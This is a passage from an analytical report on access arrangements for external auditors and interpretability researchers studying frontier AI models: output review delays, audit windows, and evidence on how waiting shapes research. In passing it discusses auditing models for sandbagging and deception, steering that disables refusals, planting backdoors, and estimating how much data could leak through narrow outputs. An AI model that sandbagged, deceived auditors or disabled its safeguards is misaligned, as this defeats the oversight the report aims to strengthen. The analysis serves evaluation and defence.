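| Median files per request | 5 | 24 |
| Median age of the oldest file in a request | 1 day | 19 days |
| Requests marked urgent | 3% | 20% |

Researchers were asking for slightly more files but holding them for almost three weeks before submitting them, so a manager who looked only at the number of requests might wrongly conclude that demand had fallen by three-quarters. The rise in urgent requests would suggest that the normal service had become too slow for people with deadlines.

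Requests can be large for reasons other than slow review. Some OpenSAFELY requests contained more than 30 files because the project had not released anything before or had a lot of supplementary data. A custodian should therefore compare projects at a similar stage and check whether request sizes changed after review times changed. It could also run a small trial, offering some projects review within a day for a month to see whether their requests become smaller and more frequent.

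### Results for the next experiment and results for publication

A researcher needs some results only to decide what to do next. The hypothetical study of truthfulness took six rounds of experiments, but a paper might need only two or three tables from them. On a secure desktop, she could look at each round's results immediately and request one review at the end. Under remote execution with human review, she would have to wait for a reviewer after every round.

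Some data custodians have released "intermediate" results after a quick check and required a second check before publication. Green and colleagues write that researchers mostly respected this arrangement, despite regular mistakes in which someone presented results that had not passed the second check. Over time, facilities made the first check stricter, until they were effectively doing the same review twice. ONS has since adopted a single level of clearance to release results faster, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*.

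Green and colleagues now recommend one check in most cases, since many researchers can work remotely on a secure desktop and see their results there. They also encourage screen sharing within a project team, so that researchers don't have to export a graph to discuss it with a colleague, although some facilities ban this. Neither helps a researcher who works by remote execution and can't see a result until the custodian returns it. A first check is still worthwhile for her if it is quick.

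A developer could automate that first check for a narrow set of results. Software might immediately return one rounded accuracy figure per layer, up to a daily limit, and send everything else to a person. This would resemble the German job system described earlier.

Researchers would sometimes need to see the model's replies as well as numbers. The researcher in the truthfulness study discovered her mistake only by reading the replies. The developer could also return short replies automatically, because customers already see the model's ordinary output. It might make an exception for experiments that weaken the model's refusals, because those replies could contain dangerous instructions.

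The choice also affects how much the developer learns about an audit while it is under way. If its staff review every result, they see each suspicion the auditor tests, including those she drops. If she works on a secure desktop, they see only what she exports, unless they also monitor her sessions. Some facilities in Kavianpour and colleagues' study do this. An auditor who has to accept continuous review could ask for reviewers who do not work on the model, and for a written rule against passing her results to the team that does.

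## What waiting does to exploratory research

A researcher who waits a week for each result will finish later than one who waits a minute, and she may also find different things. If waiting only delays her findings, a custodian can compensate by giving her longer access. But if it also changes which experiments she tries and what she notices, she may miss some findings however long she has.

The best evidence comes from studies of programmers, data analysts, biologists and economists. None of it concerns interpretability, and the waits range from half a second to months. Some studies slowed people down in the middle of a task, while others looked at barriers to starting one.

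### Programmers waiting for their results

In the 1960s, computing centres had to choose between two ways of sharing an expensive machine. Under batch processing, programmers handed in jobs and collected the results later. Under time-sharing, the computer switched between users so quickly that each could work at a terminal as if nobody else were using the computer. Critics thought time-sharing would make programmers lazy and careless.

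*Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1966) compared online and offline programming at the System Development Corporation, a software company in California. Twelve experienced programmers each debugged two programs, one to solve algebraic equations and one to get through a maze. They debugged one program online and the other under a simulated batch system that returned each result after two hours. In a second experiment, nine trainees wrote simpler programs. When working without interaction, they had to leave the system after every run and wait for a free terminal, usually for minutes.

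| Task | Mean hours of debugging, online | Mean hours of debugging, with waits |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra (experienced programmers) | 34.5 | 50.2 |
| Maze (experienced programmers) | 4.0 | 12.3 |
| Sorting numbers (trainees) | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Cube puzzle (trainees) | 9.2 | 13.6 |

The experienced programmers' hours include the time they spent waiting, which could explain much of the difference. On the maze, for example, four turnarounds would account for the extra eight hours. Individual programmers also took anywhere from six to 170 hours to debug the algebra program. With so few people, the advantage of working online was not statistically significant in the raw figures and became clear only after an adjustment for each programmer's coding speed. Lampson (1967) criticised Grant and Sackman's separate paper on this experiment for failing to consider what its numbers meant.

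The trainees lost considerably more time than they spent waiting. Sackman and colleagues suggest that an interrupted programmer has to "warm up" again and remember the details of the problem. The experienced programmers, however, used 17% to 28% less computer time when they had to wait, perhaps because they thought more and relied less on trial and error. Neither the trainees' difference in hours nor the experienced programmers' difference in computer time was statistically significant by the usual standard.

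A later set of experiments at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory separated the wait from its side effects. Morfield, Wiesen and colleagues (1969), in *Initial Experiments on the Effects of System Delay on On-Line Problem-Solving*, delayed each response from a computer by between 1 and 100 seconds. They then calculated a net time for each task:

net time = total time − (number of responses × delay)

Someone who solved a problem in 12 minutes and waited 30 seconds for each of ten responses would have a net time of seven minutes. If waiting had no side effects, the net time would be the same however long the delay.

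In the simplest task, people bent a line on a screen until it fitted between two curves. Their net time fell as the delay grew, because they used the wait to plan the next adjustment and often typed it in advance. In the second task, they worked out which mathematical operations had turned two signals into a third. In the third, they solved varied problems like those a scientist or engineer might meet. In both harder tasks, net time rose with the delay, so the delay lengthened the task by more than the wait itself. Morfield and colleagues thought long delays might be distracting.

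The four participants also wrote the paper and knew which delay they were working under, so the results are only suggestive. The tasks may have differed because people can use a wait productively when they can already see roughly what to do next. The person bending the line could still see the old picture and where the line missed. A researcher whose next step depends on the pending result needs information she hasn't seen yet.

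All of these tasks had a definite end, and participants normally worked until they reached it. The experiments could therefore show that waiting made people slower, but not whether it would lead them to different discoveries. They are most relevant to getting the code for an experiment to work, the part of interpretability that also has a definite end.

### What analysts missed with a half-second delay

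In *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis*, Liu and Heer gave each of 16 people with data analysis experience two large datasets to explore, with no set question to answer. One dataset covered 140 million US flights, and the other covered 4.5 million check-ins on a location-sharing service. The data appeared in several linked charts, so when an analyst pointed at one airline's bar, for instance, the other charts showed that airline's flights by year and by month.

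The analysts had up to 30 minutes with each dataset and said aloud anything they found interesting. For one of the two datasets, Liu and Heer secretly added half a second to the main operations, so pointing at a bar took 0.52 seconds to have an effect instead of 0.02. They had first tried a full second, but pilot participants found the system unusable.

With the delay, analysts made fewer observations, generalisations and hypotheses per minute, and looked at less of the data. They worked for about as long and asked questions at a similar rate, so boredom probably doesn't explain the drop. They still made about as many observations from single charts, but fewer generalisations across several charts, which depended on pointing and selecting. They also spent more of their time adjusting the colour scale, one of the few controls that still responded at once.

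This is the most direct evidence that waiting changes what people find. The analysts moved towards whatever was still quick, but 15 of the 16 thought that the delay had not affected how they worked, and six did not notice any difference in speed. Similarly, an auditor who could question a model immediately but had to wait two days to see its activations might ask more questions and look at fewer activations without deciding to. A custodian would probably not learn of this by surveying its users about delays.

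Analysts who had the delay in their first session also made fewer observations and generalisations in the second, when there was no delay. The comparison is between two groups of eight, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, researchers who start in a slow facility may stay cautious after it speeds up.

Two limitations of the study matter here. The analysts did not have to check whether their findings were true, and Liu and Heer did not grade the findings, so some of the lost hypotheses may have been worthless. All sessions also had the same time limit, and with another half-hour the slowed analysts might have found some of what they had missed.

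We also can't infer much about longer waits from the size of the effect. When charts respond within a fiftieth of a second, they seem to move with the analyst's hand, and a half-second delay breaks that impression. Zooming, which already took a second, suffered less from the same delay. Someone who waits a day does other work in the meantime, and her main difficulty is probably remembering where she was. The tendency to avoid slow operations may still carry over. Battle (2017) also found that delays changed analysts' strategies, more so as the delays grew, and that people who already knew the subject were more susceptible. Interpretability researchers would usually belong to that group.

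### What happened when mice became easier to get

Some research never starts because access is too much trouble. Ritchie, for example, reports analyses that people dropped rather than apply again. Studies that nobody did are hard to count, but researchers can look at how a whole field changes when access suddenly becomes easier.

In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of genetically engineered mice. Cre-lox mice let scientists switch a gene on or off in one type of tissue, and oncomice carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer. DuPont required even universities to accept strict licences, and claimed rights over later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that gave academic researchers a simple, free licence. A non-profit laboratory supplied the mice. Access to other engineered mice did not change.

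Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used these agreements to test how easier access affects research. They started with more than 2,000 papers that each introduced a new mouse, because scientists who use a mouse usually cite the paper that introduced it. After the agreements, citations to papers on the affected mice rose by 21% compared with citations to the other papers.

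To see whether the additional research was different, Murray and colleagues counted a citing paper as new in direction if it had a keyword that no earlier paper citing the same mouse had used. The number of papers with new keywords rose by 25%, while the number with only familiar ones did not change significantly. If the old restrictions had merely reduced the amount of research, both groups should have grown. Much of the increase came from senior scientists who had not cited that mouse before.

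The exact figures vary between versions of the study. In his lecture slides, *Économie de la science*, Aghion (2016) reports an increase of 30% overall and 26% for papers with new keywords, from a slightly different sample. In the published version, which has the same title as the draft, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) likewise conclude that openness brought in new researchers and more diverse lines of work. They add that scientists did not create fewer new mice as a result, which counters the worry that weaker control over an invention discourages inventors.

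The two agreements had different effects. Before them, Cre-lox mice were hard for scientists to get, while oncomice were available but anyone who used them for something commercially promising risked a claim from DuPont. In the 2008 draft, citations to Cre-lox mice in basic research journals rose by 78% after the agreement, whereas citations to oncomice rose by 56% in applied journals and did not change significantly in basic ones. In each case, research grew most where the old terms had probably discouraged it most. By analogy, if a developer lets researchers study its model but keeps a veto over findings about safety failures, it should expect fewer people to look for such failures. The 78% figure is imprecise because the sample contained only 52 Cre-lox mice.

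A new keyword is also a crude sign of a new idea, and the agreements reduced cost, legal risk and paperwork together, so we can't tell from this study how much the waiting alone mattered. Once a laboratory had its mice, it could run experiments at its own pace, which a researcher in a slow secure facility can't do.

### What happened when data centres moved closer

US research data centres are a closer match. For most of the centres' history, economists had to visit one in person to use the Census Bureau's confidential data. Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023), in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, studied what happened as the network grew to 31 centres between 1994 and 2019. They followed 10,060 economists who mainly worked with data and compared those whose institution gained a centre with similar economists elsewhere.

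A local centre raised an economist's use of the confidential data by 116% to 118% of the sample average. It also led to about 18% more publications in leading journals, and to more citations in policy documents. Economists became more likely to work on topics associated with the data. Some of the benefit went to people who never used the data but either had colleagues who did or built on papers that had used it.

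The timing of the openings makes it fairly likely that the centres caused these changes. Administrators told Nagaraj and Tranchero that the timing often depended on accidents such as a change of university leadership, and that funders wanted to spread centres across the country. But a new centre only saved economists a journey, and they still had to go through project approval, security checks and output review. The study therefore shows that researchers respond strongly to convenience, but it does not test how they would respond to quicker approval or review.

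Barriers also affect who does the research. Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026) report in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* that use of the confidential data is still mostly limited to established researchers at prestigious institutions. These researchers can wait for access, but a doctoral student with two years of funding left may sensibly choose another topic. If the same happened with closed AI models, developers would hear mainly from a few well-funded groups. In the mouse study, much of the growth came from researchers new to a particular mouse, so keeping newcomers out could narrow the range of questions.

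### The case for making researchers commit first

A reasonable argument for waiting is that a researcher who can get an answer every minute can keep trying analyses until one gives her the answer she wants, perhaps without realising it. If she runs 20 independent tests for effects that do not exist, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, her chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

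Interpretability researchers have many opportunities to mistake a lucky result for a real one. Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each of a model's 80 layers to tell true statements from false ones, and tests each probe on 100 statements. If every probe performs at chance and their errors are independent, the probes will average about 50 correct answers, but the best one will typically get about 62. She could easily conclude that she had found the layer where the model represents truth, but the same probe would get only about 50 right on 100 new statements.

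Making each attempt take more time or effort can encourage people to think. Liu and Heer recount experiments by O'Hara and Payne with a sliding-tile puzzle. When players had to type a command instead of pressing a key, they planned more and solved the puzzle in fewer moves. But a player can see the whole puzzle from the start, so she can work out the consequences of a move in her head, which a researcher can't do with an unfamiliar model.

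The better argument is for committing to a plan in advance. Pre-registration means recording a hypothesis and how to test it before seeing the results. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study however it turns out. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

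Psychologists are unlikely to guess right 96% of the time, so the ordinary literature must be leaving out many failures. The gap between ordinary papers and registered reports may also have causes other than self-deception. Journals may reject negative results, and researchers may not write them up. Registered reports also repeat earlier studies more often, and authors may prefer the format when they expect a hypothesis to fail. Still, the gap is so large that anyone who relies on a finding should want to know whether the researcher chose the test before or after seeing the data.

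### Why this supports slow confirmation and quick exploration

An application for project approval resembles a pre-registration because it often requires hypotheses, methods and even blank tables. A custodian might therefore think that its slow procedures make research more reliable, and they could help with one part of the work, confirming a finding. At that stage the researcher already has a specific claim, can describe the test completely, and needs the result only once, so a week's wait delays her by just a week.

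A researcher who is exploring doesn't yet have a claim to commit to. A false lead at this stage wastes some of her time but does little other harm if she tests it properly before telling anyone. Requiring her to settle on a plan too early can even make a mistake harder to find. In the invented study of truthfulness, a pre-registered test of the three neurons on new sentences about honesty would probably have succeeded, and the researcher might never have tried the unrelated prompts that exposed her mistake.

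A researcher can also wait for weeks without committing to a test in advance, or commit in ten minutes by saving the prompts, the measure and the threshold for success in a timestamped file, and then run the test at once. If she submits 200 experiments in one batch and reports the most striking result, she has the same problem as someone who ran them one by one. Large batches are a sensible response to slow turnaround, but they make lucky results more likely, so she needs to correct for the number of tests or repeat the best one on new material.

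Suppose she has 400 true and false statements. She could explore with 200 of them and leave the other 200 with the custodian. She tries whatever she likes on the first set and settles on one layer. She then writes down that a probe there will classify at least 160 of the remaining statements correctly, and the custodian runs that test once. In an audit, she should include models known to be harmless in the final test. The team in the sandbagging game suspected all three harmless models after its first phase, and such mistaken suspicion can seriously harm a developer if it reaches a published report.

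A secure facility has an advantage over a researcher working at her own desk. It can log every experiment, including failed ones, and withhold test material until she has committed to a prediction. Readers could then learn how many probes she had tried. Both measures would make her conclusions more credible without slowing her exploration.

### How to measure the effect on interpretability

The studies above give good reasons to expect that slow results would narrow interpretability research, but they do not show by how much. A custodian or funder could estimate this by running an experiment with models whose hidden behaviours the organisers know, such as the 56 that Sheshadri and colleagues released.

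Several teams would investigate the models with the same tools and computing power. Some would get results immediately, others after a day or a week. The organisers would record what each team found, which harmless behaviours it wrongly reported, and which kinds of experiment it stopped using. They would score each team once on a fixed date and once after a fixed number of rounds of experiments. If the slow teams did worse on the date but equally well after the same number of rounds, delay would mostly be postponing their findings. If they were still behind after the same number of rounds, delay would also be reducing how much they achieved per round.

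Each team would have to work under both fast and slow conditions, on different models, because people vary so much. In the 1966 experiment, the differences between programmers were far bigger than the difference between working online and waiting. Organisers could run AI agents through the same investigations thousands of times at much lower cost. But an agent with a saved record of its work would not lose its train of thought over a weekend, so its results would show mainly what happens when an investigator gets fewer rounds. Measuring the effect of interruption would still require human teams.

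## Fitting the work into an audit's calendar: a worked example

An auditor usually has the model for a fixed number of days, so unlike a researcher without a deadline, she can't make up for slow results by finishing late. The longer she waits for each result, the fewer steps she can take that depend on earlier results. Before she agrees to the terms, she can estimate how many such steps will fit.

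### How long auditors get with a model

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code for the most advanced models. Developers who sign it agree to give evaluators enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The chapter gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods. A shorter period is therefore not automatically a breach, and a new method may need a longer one.

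Signatories also agree to use independent outside evaluators and give them adequate time. A developer can do without them if its model is no more dangerous than a suitable earlier one, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early and found none. Signatories promise not to store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, so a developer that wanted to review every result would need the evaluators' consent.

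The calculations below count time spent waiting for approval and output review toward the 20 days. An auditor could argue for the more generous assumption that this time is excluded, since the chapter lists neither approval nor output review among its tasks.

Auditors have often had much less time. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, and Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, no developer appeared to have given anyone more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually find only obvious problems because they don't have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. They would allow more than 20 days for white-box work because its methods are still experimental.

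Access was still uneven in late 2026. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before its September release and called the evaluation preliminary. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote that the AI Security Institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time Anthropic had left it out. The exclusion ended with the next version, whose system card has a section on the institute's testing, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

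### How many steps fit in 20 days

The auditor can estimate the longest chain of dependent steps that will fit with one formula:

dependent steps = (days available − approval − final review) ÷ (work + queue + review per step), rounded down

"Work" is the time she needs to write an experiment, run it and interpret the result. "Queue" is the wait for a machine. "Review per step" is the wait for a reviewer before she can see a result, and "final review" is the check on whatever she wants to publish. She has to measure all four in the same unit, such as working hours.

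Suppose she has 20 eight-hour days, or 160 hours, her approval is already in place, and each step takes an hour of work. In a live session, she sees each result immediately and reserves the last five days for one review of everything she wants to take out. Under remote execution with human review, a reviewer clears each result before she sees it, so she needs no final review. The example uses review times of two and five working days, which are similar to those at OpenSAFELY and, before 2023, at ONS. It assumes reviewers never reject anything.

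| Arrangement | Hours available | Hours per step | Dependent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live session, one 5-day review at the end | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| The same, with a one-hour queue before each step | 120 | 2 | 60 |
| Review of every result, 2 days each | 160 | 17 | 9 |
| Review of every result, 5 days each | 160 | 41 | 3 |

These numbers are illustrative, and the larger ones are upper limits that nobody would reach, because an auditor also has to read transcripts, attend meetings and write a report. If the developer wanted five more days to check the finished report after reviewing every result, the last two rows would fall to seven and two steps.

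The table is most useful next to an estimate of how many rounds the project needs. The nine rounds in the plan sketched earlier would just fit, with seven hours left over, if each review took two days, but would not come close to fitting if each took five. In a live session she could spend more than a day on each round.

With five-day reviews, she could complete the hypothetical study of truthfulness only in its well-planned version, which takes three rounds. If she chose each experiment as she went, the 20 days would end before she had searched for the neurons responsible.

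### What batches and extra staff can do

If she submits 50 experiments in each of the three rounds, she completes 150, more than the 120 she could run one by one in a live session. But each batch can build only on the results of earlier ones, so her longest chain of dependent experiments still has three steps. Batches would have suited the 21 training runs in the sandbagging audit, but they would help much less with finding out why a deception probe fires on a harmless model.

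She can also pursue other lines of investigation while she waits. If each step takes an hour of work and two days of review, she could keep 17 lines going and complete eight or nine steps in each by the end of the audit. This is a good use of her time if she has 17 promising places to start, but it doesn't help her follow one strong suspicion for 20 steps.

Extra staff have the same limitation. Four auditors have 640 person-hours in 20 days, four times as many as the sandbagging team had in its first phase. They can read more transcripts, prepare larger batches and perhaps finish each step faster. But if the next experiment depends on a result still under review, all four have to wait for it.

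### Shorter windows

The same calculation gives much worse results for shorter periods. The table below uses the 10 business days that METR had with Claude Opus 5.5 and the one week that evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, with all other assumptions unchanged.

| Arrangement | Steps in 10 days | Steps in 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Live session, one 5-day review at the end | 40 | 0 |
| The same, with a one-hour queue before each step | 20 | 0 |
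| Review of every result, 2 days each | 4 | 2 |
| Review of every result, 5 days each | 1 | 0 |

In a one-week window, the final review takes the whole week, leaving no time for any steps, even in a live session. If the developer cut that review to two days, the auditor would have time for 24 steps in a live session, or 12 with the queue. If the developer let the review happen after the window closed, she would have time for 40 steps in a live session.

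Even if output review runs late, the auditor can still warn the developer before the release. The review is meant to keep the developer's secrets from getting out, and the developer's own safety team may already know them. The auditor could therefore work until the last afternoon and tell that team what she had found before the release, while regulators and the public waited for the cleared version. For this to work, her contract should let her report directly to whoever decides on the release. It should also set a date for the public version, because the developer would be under less pressure to finish the review once the model was out.

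Developers review evaluators' reports before publication. METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions because of it, but warned readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. A final review can also remove a lot of material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

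### Approval that starts too late

These figures all assume that the auditor has approval on the first day. Eight weeks, or 40 working days, is a fairly ordinary wait for approval at a secure data centre. If she applied on the day the model arrived, the numerator of the formula would be 20 − 40 = −20 days, even before subtracting time for any final review. Approval would come four weeks after the window had closed, so shorter queues or faster reviews could not help her.

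To have the full 20 days, she would need to apply at least eight weeks before the model arrived, when the developer might still be training it and neither she nor the developer could describe its behaviour. The broader application suggested earlier would not solve this, because she would still have to apply again for each new model. Permission would have to cover the developer's next release, whatever that turned out to be, and limit the people, operations and outputs instead of the model.

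A developer could also keep evaluators inside the company permanently. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Such a team could in principle start on a new model as soon as the developer's staff did. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two risk assessment exercises in 2026, from February to March and from August to October. Both appear to have lasted much longer than the usual window before a release. However, few organisations could get such access, and evaluators who work alongside a developer's staff for months may find it harder to stay independent.

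### How far the result depends on the assumptions

An hour per step is a guess. A small patching experiment might take a few minutes, especially if an AI agent writes the code and reads the output, while a training run might take a day. The next table repeats the 20-day calculation for different amounts of work.

| Work per step | Live session | With a one-hour queue | Every result reviewed in 2 days | Every result reviewed in 5 days |
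|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1,440 | 110 | 9 | 3 |
| 1 hour | 120 | 60 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 hours | 30 | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| 8 hours | 15 | 13 | 6 | 3 |

With five-day reviews, the auditor gets three steps whether each takes five minutes or a full day, so better tools and faster chips would not give her more. In a live session, they would give her many more. As agents take over more of the work, slow review will therefore reduce what an auditor can do by a larger share. The table also shows that slow review is more tolerable when the steps themselves are long. If every step is a day-long training run, two-day reviews cut her from 15 steps to six, a much smaller loss than the drop from 120 to nine with shorter steps.

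Rejected outputs further reduce the number of steps. If one result is rejected and the corrected version needs another full review, she loses one step under either form of per-result review, leaving eight or two. In a live session the rejection comes at the end, when it may be more serious, because she would miss the deadline if she had reserved only five days for review. Reserving ten to be safe would cut her from 120 steps to 80.

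Review times also vary, so a long chain of reviews is likely to include a slow one. At OpenSAFELY, about 9% of requests took more than seven days to get a first reply. If that were true of an auditor's reviews and the delays were independent, the chance of at least one such delay in nine reviews would be about 57% (1 − 0.91⁹). A single delay of that length would mean she completes at least one fewer step. An auditor should therefore ask for a limit on how long the slowest reviews can take, as well as a good average.

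The largest improvement comes from sending fewer results to a reviewer. Suppose she can see nine in ten results immediately and has to wait only for the tenth. Ten steps then take ten hours of work and one review, which is 26 hours instead of 170 if a review takes two days. In 20 days she can complete 60 steps instead of nine, or 30 instead of three if reviews take five days. A developer that used remote execution could get close to this with the automatic first check suggested earlier.

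On a secure desktop the improvement is greater still, because she can usually keep working while the reviewer checks her exports. She would have to stop only if her next step depended on something outside the desktop, such as a colleague's opinion of a graph. As long as the last export cleared review in time, the nine in ten results that stayed on the desktop would not delay her.

The auditor can also turn the formula around to find the turnaround time she needs:

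longest acceptable wait per step = (time available ÷ steps needed) − work per step

If each of the nine steps takes an hour of work and there is no separate final review, she could wait almost 17 working hours at each step in a 20-day window, just under eight in a 10-day window, and about three and a half in a week. She can use these limits to negotiate review times. A developer that insisted on reviewing every result in a one-week audit would need reviewers who answered the same morning or afternoon.

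### When a newer model arrives first

A long approval can use up time in the audit window, and the developer may release a better model before it ends. Suppose a researcher had applied to study Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, the date of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, according to its *System Card* (2026). An eight-week approval would have arrived on 27 October. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of the next version on 9 November, the tenth of her 20 working days and two weeks before she would have finished.

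Public models are also rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Mowshowitz, METR has estimated that AI is speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. At 1.9 times the usual pace, about 23 weeks' worth of progress would happen during eight weeks of approval and four weeks of auditing, and about 34 weeks' worth during the 18 weeks that an average ONS project takes to get usable data.

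The estimate covers only one company and does not show how quickly a finding about deception or sandbagging goes out of date. Customers may also keep using an older model for months, and a late finding can still correct the record. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July, about 16 weeks earlier. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which would have been more useful to know in July.

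The model may change during the audit. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can alter it so much in the last 20 business days that the released version differs from the one evaluators tested. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. They also want major events, such as a new release, to trigger a new review.

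An auditor can make that fresh review much shorter if she saves her code, prompts and predictions. Finding a hidden behaviour in one version might take nine dependent steps. She could then run all nine experiments on the next version as a single batch, with a program retraining each probe and choosing its best layer. She would need new dependent steps only where the results differed, so a second audit might fit into a week even if the first took a month. If her permission didn't cover the new version, she would have to wait for another approval before submitting the batch.

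## Choosing an arrangement that fits the work

A researcher can use more than one arrangement in a project, sending some experiments through slow review and saving quick access for the rest. An experiment can go through slow review if she already knows what she would do with every likely result. Otherwise, it probably needs quick access.

### Sorting the work by how much delay it tolerates

Re-running a published probe can wait in a queue, because the code and the examples already exist and the result is an accuracy figure to compare with the published one. A fixed test set can also wait, for the same reason. So can an intervention whose effect she has predicted in advance, for example that steering with a certain pattern will at least double how often the model cheats on a task.

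A researcher searching for a hypothesis needs quick access to the model, because each result changes what she looks for next. She needs it even more when debugging, since she can lose a whole round to a typing error and learn nothing about the model. Following up an anomaly may take only three or four steps, but she can't predict when one will appear, so she needs to keep some quick access in reserve.

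How soon a researcher needs a result is separate from how deep her access has to be. Retraining a published probe requires activations but can wait a week. A tester trying to talk a model out of its refusals needs only its replies, but may try 50 wordings in an afternoon. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend matching depth to the question. They think an ordinary interface is enough to study obvious bias or reliability on unfamiliar inputs, but that studying deception and power-seeking requires access to the model's internals. For those cases they describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an evaluator run any process on the model without copying its weights.

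In their January 2026 proposal for auditing the most advanced developers, Brundage and colleagues tie an audit's depth to how long it lasts. They define four levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level of assurance | Length | Access to the model | Feasible when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries, written reasoning and word scores | Already |
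| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years | All internals of all models | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Weights, training data and checks on hardware | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year above that. Auditors would use some model internals at level 2, for example to look for sandbagging, but comprehensive interpretability research appears only at level 3. Auditors at that level could also examine any area of concern, so they would not need an amendment each time their question changed. An auditor who accepts a three-week engagement should therefore expect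 to do mostly black-box work.

### Approving people and the environment before a model arrives

A developer can screen researchers, check their equipment and agree on permitted operations before a particular model is ready. When a new model is ready, an administrator adds it to the list and issues logins. Without this advance work, an approval that takes eight weeks would use up an entire 20-day audit window. Approval by precedent also saves time, but only after the developer has handled similar applications.

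Under standing approval, the developer gives up the chance to judge each researcher against each model, including one that turns out to be unusually dangerous. It also has more accounts to track. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded report from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists access that outlasts its purpose among the main security risks. It recommends logins that expire automatically and regular checks for dormant accounts. Standing approval allows both, because a researcher's clearance could last two years while her login to each model lasted four weeks.

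METR's employee-level access at Anthropic comes close to this, but a long relationship does not guarantee access to the next model. The UK AI Security Institute had assessed 30 models in two years, according to Hurel and colleagues. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that neither company would give the institute its new models to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. A researcher with standing approval should therefore ask for a contract that gives her access to new models by default and requires the developer to explain any exclusion in writing.

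### Working live and reviewing only what leaves

A secure desktop suits hypothesis search better than any form of remote execution with human review, because the researcher sees each result immediately.

In return, the developer lets her see results that nobody has checked. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and rated the risks of different kinds of access, giving indicative judgements rather than measurements. They rate reading a model's internals as high risk for model theft and accidental exposure, and medium risk in most other respects. They consider changing the internals the most dangerous overall, because an attacker could plant a hidden backdoor or remove safeguards.

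Their category of changing the internals includes changes to activations, so it covers patching and steering as well as retraining. This seems too broad for interpretability, because patching and steering affect only a single run and leave the stored weights unchanged, while a backdoor has to persist across runs. A developer can deal with lasting changes by giving the researcher a temporary copy of the model and deleting it afterwards. Steering can still turn off a model's refusals during a run, so the developer has good reason to log runs that use it.

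Logs of evaluators' sessions can show the developer what the tests are. Hurel and colleagues want someone to review these logs, but Brundage and colleagues want environments in which the developer cannot watch or influence the tests, since it could train the model to pass them. One compromise is to send the logs to a security team that doesn't work on the model, or to an outside body that opens them only after an incident.

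The weights should stay on the developer's machines, however much of the model the researcher can see. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and someone published the full weights on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Live access to a model on the developer's machines lets researchers study it without receiving a file that could be leaked.

### Releasing routine results automatically

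Under remote execution, a program could release pre-approved types of result immediately and leave the rest for a person to review. The approved types have to cover most of what the researcher does. In the 20-day example, she could complete about 60 steps if one result in ten needed a two-day review, but only about 27 if three in ten did.

A narrow output format can reveal very little, as a rough calculation shows. If the program returns one probe accuracy for each of a model's 80 layers, rounded to a whole percentage, each figure has 101 possible values. It can therefore carry at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, and the whole table can carry about 67 bytes. With a limit of 100 tables a day, about 6.7 kilobytes could leave daily. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so copying the weights out this way would take about 57,000 years.

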